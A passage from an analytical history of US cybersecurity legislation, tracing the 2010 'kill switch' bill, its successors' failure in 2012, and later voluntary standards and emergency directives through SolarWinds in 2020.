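If the disconnection left part of a city without power for six hours, a bakery that lost a day's trade could not sue the company. It would bear the loss itself, although the order was made for everyone's benefit. A patient seriously injured because a medical device stopped could sue, and the government would pay if the patient won.

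The bill could affect the public internet only if the listed system belonged to a telecommunications carrier. The director could then order the carrier to block traffic aimed at that system, but could restrict other people's messages passing over it only after determining that no other measure would work. The power to restrict those messages was the closest thing in the bill to a kill switch.

### A narrower power than the old one?

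The sponsors' main argument was that the president already had a much blunter power. They made it on June 23 in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet that answered five criticisms of the bill. The fact sheet called his authority under Section 706 "nearly unchecked" because he could close or take over wire facilities without telling Congress first. It said S. 3480 would make him "far less likely" to use that authority by giving him a more precise one.

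The argument depended on testimony Reitinger had given eight days earlier. In his written statement, he had named Section 706 as one source of authority in a cyber emergency. Collins asked whether any legal research, FCC opinion or court decision showed that the section covered an attack short of a threat of war. Reitinger did not name one. He called the section "hoary", mentioned other laws the president could use, and conceded that many legal questions had no answer. He said the administration preferred to see whether it could make existing laws fit, and that he could not take a position on the bill.

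Collins called reliance on a Second World War law "foolhardy". Lieberman said he saw nothing in the law that would let a president order a patch for part of the electric grid. He did not want lawyers arguing in front of the president while an attack was coming. The committee's report also doubted that the law authorized any order milder than closing a network, or orders to companies outside the communications sector.

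Reitinger's testimony supports part of the sponsors' case. It shows that officials would have turned to Section 706 in an emergency, which is a good reason to want a clearer law. But it does not settle whether the section covers the internet, which lawyers still dispute. The sponsors were therefore comparing their bill with a power that a court might not have recognized.

The bill also left Section 706 in force. A president who found the new limits inconvenient could have proclaimed a threat of war and used the old power instead. The sponsors could probably claim, at most, that the bill made this "far less likely". Their spokeswoman, Leslie Phillips, overstated its effect when she said it would "replace the sledgehammer of the 1934 Communications Act with a scalpel".

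S. 3480 would have allowed milder orders than Section 706, for shorter periods and with more supervision by Congress. But it would have reached banks, power companies and water systems, which Section 706 does not clearly cover, and the president could have used it without a threat of war.

### How the "kill switch" label stuck

Phillips's remark comes from an article by Megan Carpentier of the news site TPM, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reprinted in *What Key Groups and Experts Are Saying*. Carpentier traced the uproar to Declan McCullagh, chief political correspondent of the technology site CNET. By her account, he had written that Lieberman meant to give the president an "Internet kill switch". He had also reported that broadband providers, search engines and software firms would have to comply immediately with emergency orders.

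Carpentier thought this slightly misleading. She found that the department's industry advisory council included telecommunications, hardware and security companies but no search engines. That was weak evidence, since the council's membership was not the list of covered systems. The existing list was not public, so people outside the government could not check which companies an emergency order might reach.

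Lieberman made the "kill switch" label harder to dispel. At the June 15 hearing, he had said that a president might order a company to install a patch, take down part of its network, or stop accepting traffic from "Country A". On CNN on June 20, he said that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability. He meant a defence against foreign attack, but China was also known for censoring what its citizens could read online, so the comparison gave opponents a quotation they could use against the bill whatever its safeguards. Three days later the sponsors issued their fact sheet, which listed the kill switch as the first of five myths.

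Their denial was accurate about the internet as a whole, since the bill had no provision for shutting all of it down. Its most explicit power of disconnection let the director isolate a federal agency's network if the agency ignored instructions to fix a serious weakness. But the bill did allow partial cuts to private networks. When Carpentier asked Phillips what the emergency measures might include, she mentioned a software patch and "a way to deny traffic from a certain country". Blocking a whole country's traffic would cut off its businesses, its journalists and the relatives of people in the United States, along with any attackers.

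Conflicting press coverage made the limits on the president's power hard to follow. According to one article that the committee reprinted, the president had six months before he needed Congress's approval, while Carpentier wrote that he could get a single 30-day extension. The rewritten bill set the limit at 120 days.

### What the civil-liberties groups asked for

On June 23 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and 21 other groups wrote to the sponsors. The letter, *Civil Liberties Issues in Cybersecurity Bill* (2010), brought together organizations that seldom agree, from the National Lawyers Guild on the left to a gun-rights committee and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. They asked for changes to the bill, without calling for its rejection or using the phrase "kill switch".

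Their first concern was that the bill defined covered critical infrastructure too loosely, so the list might include parts of the internet that people use every day to speak and read. Their second was that the government could order "unspecified" actions for 30 days at a time and renew them indefinitely. Those actions might include shutting down or limiting communications.

The groups wanted the bill to list the permitted actions and to require any order that restricted speech to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in First Amendment law. The government would have to show a compelling interest, tailor the order narrowly to it, and choose the least restrictive means available. The groups also wanted an independent assessor to examine the effect on free speech and privacy after each emergency.

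The senators had already been negotiating with some of the critics, and the text the committee adopted the next day met several of these objections.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, June 10 | Bill as the committee rewrote it, June 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an emergency | 30-day periods, which the president could keep renewing | The same periods, but only Congress could extend measures past 120 days |
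| Traffic passing over a listed system | No specific protection | The director could restrict it only after finding that nothing else would work |
| What counts as a catastrophe | A loose definition | Named factors: deaths, economic loss, evacuations and damage to national security |
| Government takeover | The sponsors said the bill did not permit it | An express ban |
| A company's alternative measure | It had to deal with the weakness, and earned less legal protection than obeying the order | It had to work at least as well as the order, and earned the same protection |

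The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that had signed the coalition's letter, assessed the rewritten bill in a separate letter. Its project director, Gregory Nojeim, called the bill "thoughtful, sophisticated and comprehensive" and welcomed the new time limit, the clearer definition and the protection for passing traffic. He also approved of keeping the National Security Agency and the Defense Department from running the security of civilian networks, since military control would have meant more secrecy.

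Nojeim noticed that the traffic clause, by forbidding the government to restrict communications except as a last resort, implied that the government could restrict them as a last resort. This confirmed the coalition's fear that the emergency power might go this far. The new limit was still an improvement, because the original clause would have allowed the same orders without requiring officials to look for an alternative.

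He still had several objections. The bill did not say what actions the director could compel, and he asked the senators to specify them. Owners could appeal a listing within the department but not to a federal court. The definitions in the incident-reporting requirement were so broad that reports might include personal information. The bill also let the department use equipment at internet providers to monitor traffic to and from federal agencies, which risked picking up private messages.

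The most important demand that the sponsors did not meet was for a list of permitted actions. They could already name the orders they had in mind, such as installing a patch, blocking an attack signature or refusing traffic from one country. They could have written these into the bill and required a separate vote of Congress for anything more severe, although a fixed list might leave out a measure that a new kind of attack required. These limits would also have answered the kill-switch charge better than a fact sheet, because voters and judges could have read them in the law itself.

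### Where the companies stood

The committee collected statements of support from businesses. Verizon's head of federal relations, Peter Davidson, said the bill would help the country deal more effectively with cyber threats and welcomed its cooperative approach. Symantec supported the bill, while Microsoft strongly supported its intended outcomes and key provisions. McAfee praised the sponsors but wanted to refine the rules on security standards, purchasing and incident reports.

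At the June hearing, Verizon's chief network security officer, Sara Santarelli, had called the bill a positive step, though she did not agree with every provision. She said network operators had stopped the Slammer worm in 2003 by acting quickly, "without extraneous briefing, consultations, or declarations". About 30 organizations had formed an international group to fight a later worm, Conficker, and shared what they learned. She thought government should not slow such work down, but could remove legal barriers to sharing information and require equipment makers to improve their products.

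The protection from lawsuits was probably a large part of the appeal for companies like Verizon. Lieberman explained that a company might know it ought to disconnect part of its network during an attack but hesitate because its customers could sue over the losses. A government order would let the company act in the national interest without that risk, so the emergency power was partly a benefit to it.

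Electricity companies had a more practical worry, that a wrong move on a running power system could do harm. Steven Naumann of Exelon, who spoke for two of the industry's trade associations, warned of this risk and said officials had to consult the system's operators. He liked the bill's narrow scope and the prospect of one agency coordinating the rules. Exelon answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal energy regulator and two state commissions. He also wanted intelligence about threats, which only the government could collect.

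Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training company, compared companies that warned of unintended consequences to taxi drivers who block the road to protect their fares while the army is trying to reach a nuclear bomb. The comparison was unfair to Naumann, who was concerned about the safety of the grid, not his company's profits. But Paller had a point about incentives, because a company does not bear the full cost of a blackout caused by its own failure. Philip Lieberman, president of Lieberman Software, said utilities were on a "suicide mission" with their internal security and that the government needed to force them to improve. His company tried to sell them security software, but they usually chose something cheaper.

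Other companies disliked the idea of taking orders at all. Wyatt Kash, an editor who supported the bill in Federal Computer Week, acknowledged that industry had been vocal about the emergency clause, complaining that government moved too slowly and should not tell private companies how to manage their risks. The committee's collection of supportive statements also included one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, but the Chamber had not endorsed the bill and said it was still analyzing the effect on business.

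## Why the bills stalled, 2011 to 2012

S. 3480 expired in the first days of January 2011, when a new Congress took office. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, introduced a placeholder bill that month to mark cybersecurity as a priority, and Lieberman, Collins and Carper prepared to reintroduce their own bill. The Egyptian government shut down its country's internet before they reintroduced it.

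### Egypt's blackout

Late on January 27, after three days of mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, most of Egypt dropped off the global network. The government had reportedly telephoned the country's five largest telecommunications companies, according to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011). Thompson's *Not Like an Egyptian* also cites a report that officials threw a breaker at a central exchange, so it is unclear how much the shutdown depended on the companies' cooperation. Service returned on February 2. CCIA, an American trade association for computer and communications companies, quoted an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that the blackout cost Egypt about $90 million. The blackout also brought more protesters into the streets, and Mubarak resigned on February 11.

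Until then, opponents of the American bill had described the danger in hypothetical terms or pointed to China, a comparison Lieberman himself had made. Now Egypt's president had used such a power against his own citizens, which gave opponents a recent example. Bloomberg (2011) reported that the Egyptian blackout turned some businesses and consumer groups against the bill.

The sponsors responded on February 1, while Egypt was still offline. They called Mubarak's action "totally wrong" and said he had meant to silence criticism, while their bill dealt with attacks from outside. They promised that any new version would expressly forbid the president from doing what Mubarak had done. Free Press (2011), a media-policy group, announced the next day that it would reject any bill without such a ban.

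The comparison with Egypt described the 2010 bill poorly. The president could have acted only against an attack that threatened a catastrophe, and he would have had to deal with far more companies than Egypt's government did. Swartz (2011), in *Should the Internet have an 'off' switch?*, put the number of American internet providers at 2,000 to 4,000. Even CCIA, which opposed the emergency clause, called fears of an Egyptian-style shutdown "overblown".

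CCIA also objected that the clause was redundant if, as the sponsors argued, the president already had a broader power under Section 706, because the bill did nothing to curb that power. It expected less scrupulous governments to copy the clause without the safeguards, and it warned that hackers could exploit any override built into a network. The hacking objection fits a remote switch controlled by the government better than it fits S. 3480, under which a company's own engineers would have carried out the orders.

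### The ban in S. 413

Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced the new version, S. 413, on February 17, 2011. They changed the title from the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act to the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. Collins told the Senate that it was the bill the committee had approved in 2010 with two additions. The first let owners go to federal court to challenge the department's decision to list their systems as covered critical infrastructure. Under the second, no president, official or federal employee "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet". This ban took precedence over the rest of the bill and over Section 706 (U.S. Senate, 2011).

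The emergency power remained, and the director of the new cybersecurity center would still have given the orders. Opderbeck treats the 120-day limit on measures without a vote of Congress as new, but the committee had already written it into the 2010 bill.

The bill did not define "shut down the Internet". If the phrase meant the whole network, the ban forbade something no president could do. The bill's own findings called a shutdown "technically impossible", and Opderbeck mocked Congress for banning it. If the phrase meant any large cut in public access, the ban conflicted with the emergency power, which allowed the director to restrict other people's traffic over a listed carrier as a last resort. An order that took one carrier offline in one region would probably have fallen outside the ban, since most of the internet would have kept running.

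The reference to Section 706 was more valuable. The sponsors proposed for the first time to cut back the 1934 power, which answered a complaint from CCIA and others. But the same undefined phrase limited the cut. A president who proclaimed a threat of war could still have closed a single company's cables, because doing so would not shut down the internet.

Opderbeck found other weaknesses in the emergency clause:

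- The government could not "control" a listed system, but the bill didn't say what control meant, and it set no upper limit on the fine for disobeying an order.
- The protection for passing traffic did not cover messages sent specifically to or from a listed system. If that system was part of the internet's backbone, the exception could be very large.
- An owner could ask the department to list its system, and nobody could challenge the department's answer in court.

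The last of these deserved more attention than it got. Large carriers wanted the protection from lawsuits that came with listing, so Opderbeck expected backbone companies to volunteer. Their customers would then have depended, without any say, on networks that the government could restrict in an emergency.

The ban satisfied some critics of the 2010 bill but not the main ones. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Horbrook's *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'* (2011) called the new wording wise and said the earlier bill had never created a kill switch. Civil-liberties groups still opposed any broad government authority over the internet, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). Lieberman complained that "kill switch" had become the "death panels" of cybersecurity, a reference to the false claim that Barack Obama's health bill would let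 officials decide which patients should die. The committee held a hearing on S. 413 on May 23, 2011, and LegiScan's *US SB413* (2011) records no further action.

### From binding standards to voluntary ones

Nine months later the sponsors abandoned the emergency power. On February 14, 2012, Lieberman and Collins introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, S. 2105, with Jay Rockefeller, who had led the 2009 bill, and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee. Lieberman told the Senate that the bill contained nothing like a kill switch. He said the sponsors had considered a clause limiting the president's powers under the 1934 act, but that it was "so widely misunderstood or misrepresented that we dropped it". His description fits the ban in S. 413 better than it fits the emergency clause, which would have given the president a new power.

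A trace of the emergency clause remained in a section on "emergency planning", which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to prepare response plans clarifying the roles and authorities of government and companies in a major incident. Opderbeck thought this left emergency power to be settled later by regulation, with no guidance from Congress. He was right that the section was vague, but it described no emergency declaration or orders to disconnect, and a court would probably not have found such powers in a duty to write plans.

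The rest of S. 2105 was still compulsory. The Department of Homeland Security would have identified systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, evacuations or economic catastrophe, and their owners would have had to meet performance requirements. The department would have had to look first to existing industry practice, and a company that was already secure would have been exempt. Cisco and Oracle supported the bill.

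The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the Senate was rushing legislation that nobody had properly vetted. Lieberman replied that the bill had been three years in the making and that seven committees had held more than 20 hearings on cybersecurity. Republican Senator John McCain attacked the bill at a committee hearing two days after its introduction, according to ZwillGen's *Dire Warnings and a Few Fireworks at Committee Hearing* (2012). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Senate Cybersecurity Bill* (2012) argued that Congress should first make it easier to share information and consider regulation later if necessary.

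By July the sponsors had concluded that they could not find 60 votes for binding standards. They introduced a rewritten bill, S. 3414, on July 19, with the text printed in the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). It would have worked as follows:

1. A National Cybersecurity Council, made up of federal agencies and chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, assesses the risks in each industry and identifies the most critical categories of system. Congress has 60 days to consider each category before it takes effect.
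2. Industry groups propose security practices. The council adopts them, and can amend or add to them if they are too weak.
3. An owner that wants to join the programme certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the practices, or submits an assessment that shows it does.
4. In return, the owner is protected from punitive damages after an attack and gets faster security clearances, priority for technical help and more information about threats.
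5. If the owner falls short and does not correct the problem, the council withdraws the certificate.

None of these steps carried a fine, but the scheme was not wholly voluntary. The bill kept a duty for owners of the most critical systems to report significant incidents. A federal agency that already regulated an industry's security could also adopt the practices as binding rules, and if it had not done so within a year, it had to explain to Congress why not. This provision gave agencies no new power, as the bill stated, but it would have put pressure on them to use the powers they had.

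### Whether any emergency power was left

The nearest thing to an emergency power in S. 3414 was a procedural clause that let the council's chair act alone when necessary to prevent or mitigate an imminent threat. However, the chair could only carry out the council's responsibilities, which were to assess risks, adopt voluntary practices, warn owners and offer help on request, and none of these included the power to give orders. The bill's other titles dealt with federal agencies' own computers, research, training, government purchasing, foreign policy and information sharing.

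| Bill | Emergency orders to private companies | Security standards | Effect on Section 706 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3480, June 2010 committee text | Yes, to owners of listed systems, for up to 120 days without Congress | Binding | None |
| S. 413, February 2011 | The same | Binding | The president could not use it to "shut down the Internet" |
| S. 2105, February 2012 | None, only response plans | Binding | None |
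| S. 3414, July 2012 | None | Voluntary, unless an existing regulator made them binding | None |

Some senators still wanted narrower emergency powers. An amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2012) on July 31 would have added an emergency authority over cyber threats to the electric grid. Another, by the Republican senator Tom Coburn, would have let the president direct the Defense Department to protect the government's own systems in an emergency. Neither was part of the bill the Senate voted on. The votes of August and November 2012 concerned security standards, information sharing, and the terms on which the Senate would debate them, so they can't have been a rejection of a shutdown power.

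### Two rival bills

A group of Republicans offered an alternative called SECURE IT, which focused on information sharing. LegiScan's *US SB3342* (2012) lists nine sponsors for the June 2012 version, all Republicans. The bill authorized companies to monitor threats and use countermeasures, and left out the security standards that divided the two parties. Kay Bailey Hutchison filed it as an amendment that would have replaced all of S. 3414.

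The House had already passed a bill of this kind, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), by 248 votes to 168 in April 2012. It would have let companies share information about threats with federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), even where privacy laws otherwise prohibited it, and protected them from lawsuits if they did so in good faith. It set no security standards. The White House threatened to veto the bill, citing its weak privacy protections and its failure to address critical infrastructure. The Senate never voted on it.

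S. 3414 also had a title on information sharing, but with tighter limits. Companies would have sent their information to a civilian agency, which would have passed it on automatically to the NSA and others. The sponsors restricted the use of shared data in criminal cases and specified that constitutionally protected speech was not a cyber threat, as IVN (2012) reported. The White House strongly supported the bill.

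### The August and November votes

Reid brought S. 3414 to the floor in the last week of July, just before the summer recess. Senators filed amendments unrelated to computers. The Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2012) includes one by Jim DeMint to complete a fence along the Mexican border. Others would have restricted union contracts or repealed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial law passed after the 2008 crisis. Republicans also sought a vote on repealing Obama's health law.

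Reid then moved to end debate, which would have limited amendments to those related to the bill. The vote on August 2 was 52 to 46, eight short of the 60 needed, and it split mostly along party lines, according to ZwillGen's *Cybersecurity Legislation Fails in the Senate* (2012). The heads of the NSA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had both written letters supporting the bill.

Three months of serious attacks followed. On August 15 a virus called Shamoon erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. In September and October, attackers flooded the websites of at least nine large American banks with traffic, slowing them or knocking them offline for a day or two at a time. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Reid scheduled a second vote for November 14, a week after the elections, and offered to allow a limited list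 of amendments. The result was 51 to 47, with one fewer vote in favor than in the summer.

The debate before the second vote, printed in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), is the best evidence of what the opponents thought at the end. Neither Saxby Chambliss nor Charles Grassley mentioned a kill switch. Chambliss, a sponsor of SECURE IT, said the business community did not support the bill "for all the right reasons". He also complained that Reid, the majority leader, had "filled the tree", meaning that he had used up all the available places for amendments so that nobody else could offer one. Grassley objected to giving the Department of Homeland Security the leading role. He said the department had spent nearly $500 million on a security programme for chemical plants and, five years later, had only begun to approve the plants' plans.

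### Which explanations fit

The "kill switch" label does not appear to have been the main obstacle, because support did not recover after the emergency power was removed, and the bill failed twice without it. The label does explain why Lieberman dropped the clause, since he gave the public reaction as his reason. It probably also delayed the sponsors. In 2011 he complained that the argument over a kill switch had "eclipsed" the rest of the legislation, according to CIO's *US bill would prohibit Internet 'kill switch'*, and S. 413 never reached a committee vote. But S. 3480 had passed the same committee unanimously in June 2010, when the label was already in use, so the label alone was not enough to stop a bill.

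Opposition from business fits the sequence better. If it stalled the bills, the binding standards should have been the hardest part to pass, and the sponsors did drop them in July 2012 for lack of votes. Reid said on August 2 that cloture would fail "principally because of the Chamber of Commerce", according to the Congressional Record. He had an obvious motive for blaming a lobby that his opponents listened to, but Chambliss, who was on the other side, also gave the business community's opposition as a reason for his vote.

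This explanation does not easily account for the bill's failure even after the standards had become voluntary. The clause on existing regulators offers a partial answer. A power company could reasonably have expected its regulator to make the "voluntary" practices compulsory, especially if the regulator had to explain to Congress why it hadn't. An amendment by the Republican senator Ron Johnson, which would have delayed any regulations or standards for private companies under the act, suggests that opponents had noticed this risk. There is also evidence that the Chamber did not want a deal. Feinstein told the Senate that the Chamber's main concern about the information-sharing title was the protection it gave from lawsuits, but that the Chamber never sent the better wording she had asked for. This is only her account, and it concerns one title of the bill.

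The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from senators' own convictions. Grassley doubted the department because of its record with chemical plants, and he might have opposed the bill without any pressure from the Chamber. Most Senate Republicans were already wary of new regulation. The Chamber's opposition gave them a reason to hold firm, but nothing in the record shows how many would otherwise have voted for the bill.

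Civil-liberties objections to data sharing helped bring about the veto threat against CISPA. They also shaped the Senate bill, where several Democrats refused to let companies send information directly to the military. The Senate sponsors eventually largely met these objections. In October 2012 Anthony Romero, the head of the ACLU, said the bill's information-sharing title "strikes the right balance", and the NSA's director praised it at the same event.

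The privacy limits may have cost the bill votes. Grassley called them a step backward and compared them to the barriers between intelligence and police work that had hampered the government before the September 11 attacks. Loosening the limits would have lost some Democrats, but keeping them gave Republicans another reason to vote no.

Rivalry between committees accounts for much of the delay before 2012. In June 2010 Reid told the committees to agree on a single bill, according to Electricity Forum's *Washington wants special powers for cyber attack*. By September they had a merged draft that would have let the government shut down companies or parts of companies for up to 90 days without action by Congress (Insurance Journal, 2010). Lieberman, Collins and Carper nevertheless reintroduced their own committee's bill in 2011, and the Senate Commerce Committee (2012) dates the final merger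 to the Congress that began that year. Almost 20 months passed between Reid's instruction and the introduction of S. 2105.

The chairs of the three main committees had settled their dispute by merging their bills into S. 3414, so their rivalry could no longer explain its failure. But a similar division had opened between the parties. Collins was the only senior Republican on a major committee to sponsor S. 3414, while the sponsors of SECURE IT included the senior Republicans on the Commerce, Intelligence, Armed Services, Judiciary and Energy committees.

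Some critics argued that the president already had enough power. This argument was strongest in 2010, when Philip Reitinger of the Department of Homeland Security told senators that the administration would try to make existing law fit. The ACLU cited the same testimony as a warning, because the administration had named only the Communications Act as a source of its authority. If the argument had decided the matter, the White House would probably have stayed neutral or opposed new legislation, but it supported S. 3414 in 2012. The argument can therefore help explain the loss of the emergency clause, but not the two votes.

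Existing law may also have made it easier to vote against the bill. By November the White House had drafted an executive order that would set standards under the powers agencies already had. Lieberman himself told the Senate he was confident the president would sign it if the bill failed. A senator who disliked the bill could therefore vote against it and still expect some standards, although no opponent gave this as a reason in the debate.

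The crowded calendar certainly hurt the bill. Reid had hoped to bring S. 2105 to the floor in March or April, but the Senate did not take up its successor, S. 3414, until the end of July, in an election year. A longer debate might have allowed votes on both the unrelated amendments and the serious ones. But if time had been the only problem, S. 3414 should have done better when Reid brought it up again, and it did slightly worse. The shortage of time made it harder to settle the quarrel over amendments, which each party blamed on the other.

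The last explanation is that Congress rarely imposes duties on industry until something terrible has happened. For example, it authorized mandatory standards for the electric grid only after a major blackout. Lieberman had warned in February 2012 that it might be "September 10, 2001, all over again". The attacks of autumn 2012 did not change the outcome, but Shamoon had struck a foreign company, and the banks soon recovered. Because no American catastrophe occurred in these years, these events are consistent with the explanation but cannot test it.

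Exaggerated warnings may also have made real ones less persuasive. *Not Like an Egyptian* cites a claim that hackers could open the floodgates of the Hoover Dam and kill thousands of people. The government agency that runs the dam answered that its systems were not connected to the internet. Some people also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, but investigators traced it to soot on power line insulators.

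The evidence points to two causes at different times. Public alarm over a kill switch, which Egypt's internet shutdown made much worse, led to the removal of the emergency power by February 2012. Opposition to regulation from companies and like-minded Republicans then defeated the remaining bill. Disputes over privacy, committees and the calendar delayed the legislation or narrowed the room for compromise, but none of them explains the final result by itself.

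### What each side concluded

The sponsors had learned not to let one disputed clause endanger the rest of a bill. Lieberman gave this reason when he dropped the emergency power, and in November he described the move to voluntary standards in similar terms, saying that senators who insisted on getting everything they wanted would end up with nothing. But the concessions did not win enough Republican votes, so by the end of 2012 the sponsors had lost the rest of the legislation as well.

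Senator Barbara Mikulski, a supporter, predicted that if Congress waited for a major attack, it would probably overreact by regulating and spending too much. TNW's *Cybersecurity fails yet again in the Senate* (2012) reported that Reid declared cybersecurity "dead for this Congress" after the second vote. That left the matter to the president. An executive order could set standards, but Lieberman pointed out that it could not protect companies from lawsuits or change the laws that discouraged them from sharing information.

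The legislative process arguably worked, at least for the emergency power. In 2009 senators proposed letting the president cut off networks with no time limit and no report to Congress. Critics repeatedly asked which actions the government could order, and the sponsors never listed them in any bill. If Congress could not say what the power allowed, it had good reason not to create it. The ACLU's approval of the later information-sharing rules shows that public criticism could improve a bill as well as stop one.

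S. 413 contained the only clause that would have restricted the president's existing power, a ban on using Section 706 to shut down the internet. The sponsors dropped that clause along with the emergency power, and S. 3414 did not restore it. When Obama signed his executive order in February 2013, the 1934 law had not changed since before the first bill.

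## Voluntary standards and narrow emergency orders, 2013 to 2020

Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013, three months after the Senate's second vote. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the order was the White House's response to the failed 2012 legislation and copied its main ideas as far as existing law allowed. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), set three main tasks. Intelligence and law-enforcement chiefs had 120 days to arrange unclassified warnings for companies that attackers were targeting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, had a year to write a framework of good security practice. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyber incident could cause a regional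 or national catastrophe.

This list resembled the one in the 2010 bill, except that the government could not give orders to the companies on it. The department confidentially told owners that they were on the list, and owners could ask it to reconsider. Staff at listed companies got priority for security clearances. The secretary could not list commercial computer products or consumer services, which excluded much of what civil-liberties groups had worried about in 2010.

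The order went furthest in its instructions to regulators. Agencies that already supervised an industry's security had to compare their rules with the framework and report whether they had clear authority to impose it. If their rules fell short, they had to propose changes. These instructions resembled the clause in S. 3414 that may have alarmed companies in 2012, but they were weaker because the order only encouraged independent regulators such as the FCC to act and expressly gave no agency new authority.

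S. 3414 would have rewarded companies with protection from punitive damages, but Obama could not offer that without a statute. He asked three departments to recommend other incentives and to explain which ones would need legislation.

### How a company uses the NIST framework

NIST published the framework on February 12, 2014, a year after the order. NIST had to consult companies, invite public comment and rely on existing industry standards wherever possible. In December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into law in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, but kept the framework voluntary.

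The framework has three parts, described in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The core is a list of results that a secure organization achieves, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The 2018 version had 108 results, such as staff investigating the warnings their detection systems produce. For each result, NIST points to sections of existing technical standards that show a way to achieve it. A profile is a company's record of the results it achieves now or wants to achieve. Four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", describe how systematically the company manages risk.

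Suppose a water company works through the core and finds that its alarms go to an inbox nobody opens at weekends. It marks weekend monitoring as missing in its current profile, adds it to its target profile and looks for a remedy in the standards the core lists. Its managers then weigh the cost of weekend staff against the other gaps. If they leave the inbox unread, they break no rule. They don't have to send the profile to any official, and NIST does not check it.

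Companies could ignore the framework because no statute gave anyone general power to impose it. But defense contractors had to follow a related NIST standard under their contracts, and in May 2017 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework itself.

### What the auditors could find out

The 2014 act required GAO to review the framework regularly. People had downloaded it more than half a million times by February 2019, but a download does not show that a company changed anything. GAO asked the nine federal departments and agencies that led the government's work with the 16 critical infrastructure sectors how many companies had adopted the framework. None had measured this in 2018, and two had a method for doing so in 2020. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing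 to measure it in the other nine.

The figures that do exist are hard to generalize from:

- All 12 organizations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report used the framework, but GAO had drawn them from lists of known users.
- In a Department of Homeland Security survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of the 100 that responded used it.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 146 of 264 water utilities eligible for its free security assessments had adopted it.
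- About 95% of relevant defense contracts contained the clause requiring the NIST standard in June 2020, but the clause does not prove that a contractor complied.

The water utilities provide the best evidence that the framework can help. On average, they carried out 38% of the framework's recommended activities at their first assessment and 50% after two follow-ups, according to GAO. But these utilities had asked for and received help from EPA's assessors, so the improvement can't be credited to the framework alone.

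Making the framework compulsory did not guarantee good security either. A year after Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, a government review classed 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted parts of it.

The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial companies answer questions about the framework, and that surveying all 800,000 organizations in the sector would be difficult. Food and farming businesses were unwilling to share the information, and in January 2025 the Agriculture Department still could not tell whether the framework had improved their security. When the government gave up the power to require answers, it lost its means of finding out whether the voluntary approach worked, so the evidence does not show that the approach failed.

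### Legal protection for shared data

Executive Order 13636 could speed up government warnings to companies, but it could not remove the legal risks companies faced in sharing their own data. Congress did that in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Obama signed on December 18, 2015, as part of a large spending law. The Senate had passed its version that October by 74 votes to 21.

Before 2015, lawyers might have advised a bank that spotted an attack not to tell other banks and the government which internet addresses the attackers were using. Customers could sue if the data included their messages, competitors who shared information risked an antitrust case, and a regulator might use the report against the bank.

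The act reduced each of these risks. A company that monitors its own systems, or shares technical signs of an attack, cannot be sued for doing so if it follows the act's rules. Before sharing the data, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When it shares with the government, it generally has to send the data through the Department of Homeland Security to keep this protection. The act also relaxes antitrust law for this sharing, exempts the data from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it.

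The 2015 act gives the government no authority to command companies and does not require them to share anything. Its legal protection is also narrower than that in Lieberman's 2010 bill, which would have protected a company that disconnected part of its network under a government order. The 2015 act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing, but gives no similar immunity to a company that cuts off a customer to stop an attack.

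Privacy groups opposed the act because the department shares the data with other agencies, including the National Security Agency. Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse before reviving it.

### Orders to the government's own agencies

Congress was much more willing to authorize orders about the government's own computers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of December 2014 let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies. A year later Congress also let the secretary issue emergency directives, which can order an agency to take any lawful action on a system facing a substantial threat. This power covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not military, intelligence or other national security systems.

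The most drastic use of this power in these years came on December 13, 2020. Intruders had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued Emergency Directive 21-01 that Sunday night, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions at once and report back by noon on Monday. Agencies could not reconnect the machines without permission.

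SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the infected updates, many of them private companies. The directive was only advice for those companies. The 2010 bill would have let the government give the same instruction to the owner of a listed power plant or bank system and fine an owner who refused. Congress had kept the part of that idea that applied to federal agencies. Directives to agencies bind the government itself, except where a contractor runs the system, so they do not amount to command authority.

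### The grid security emergency

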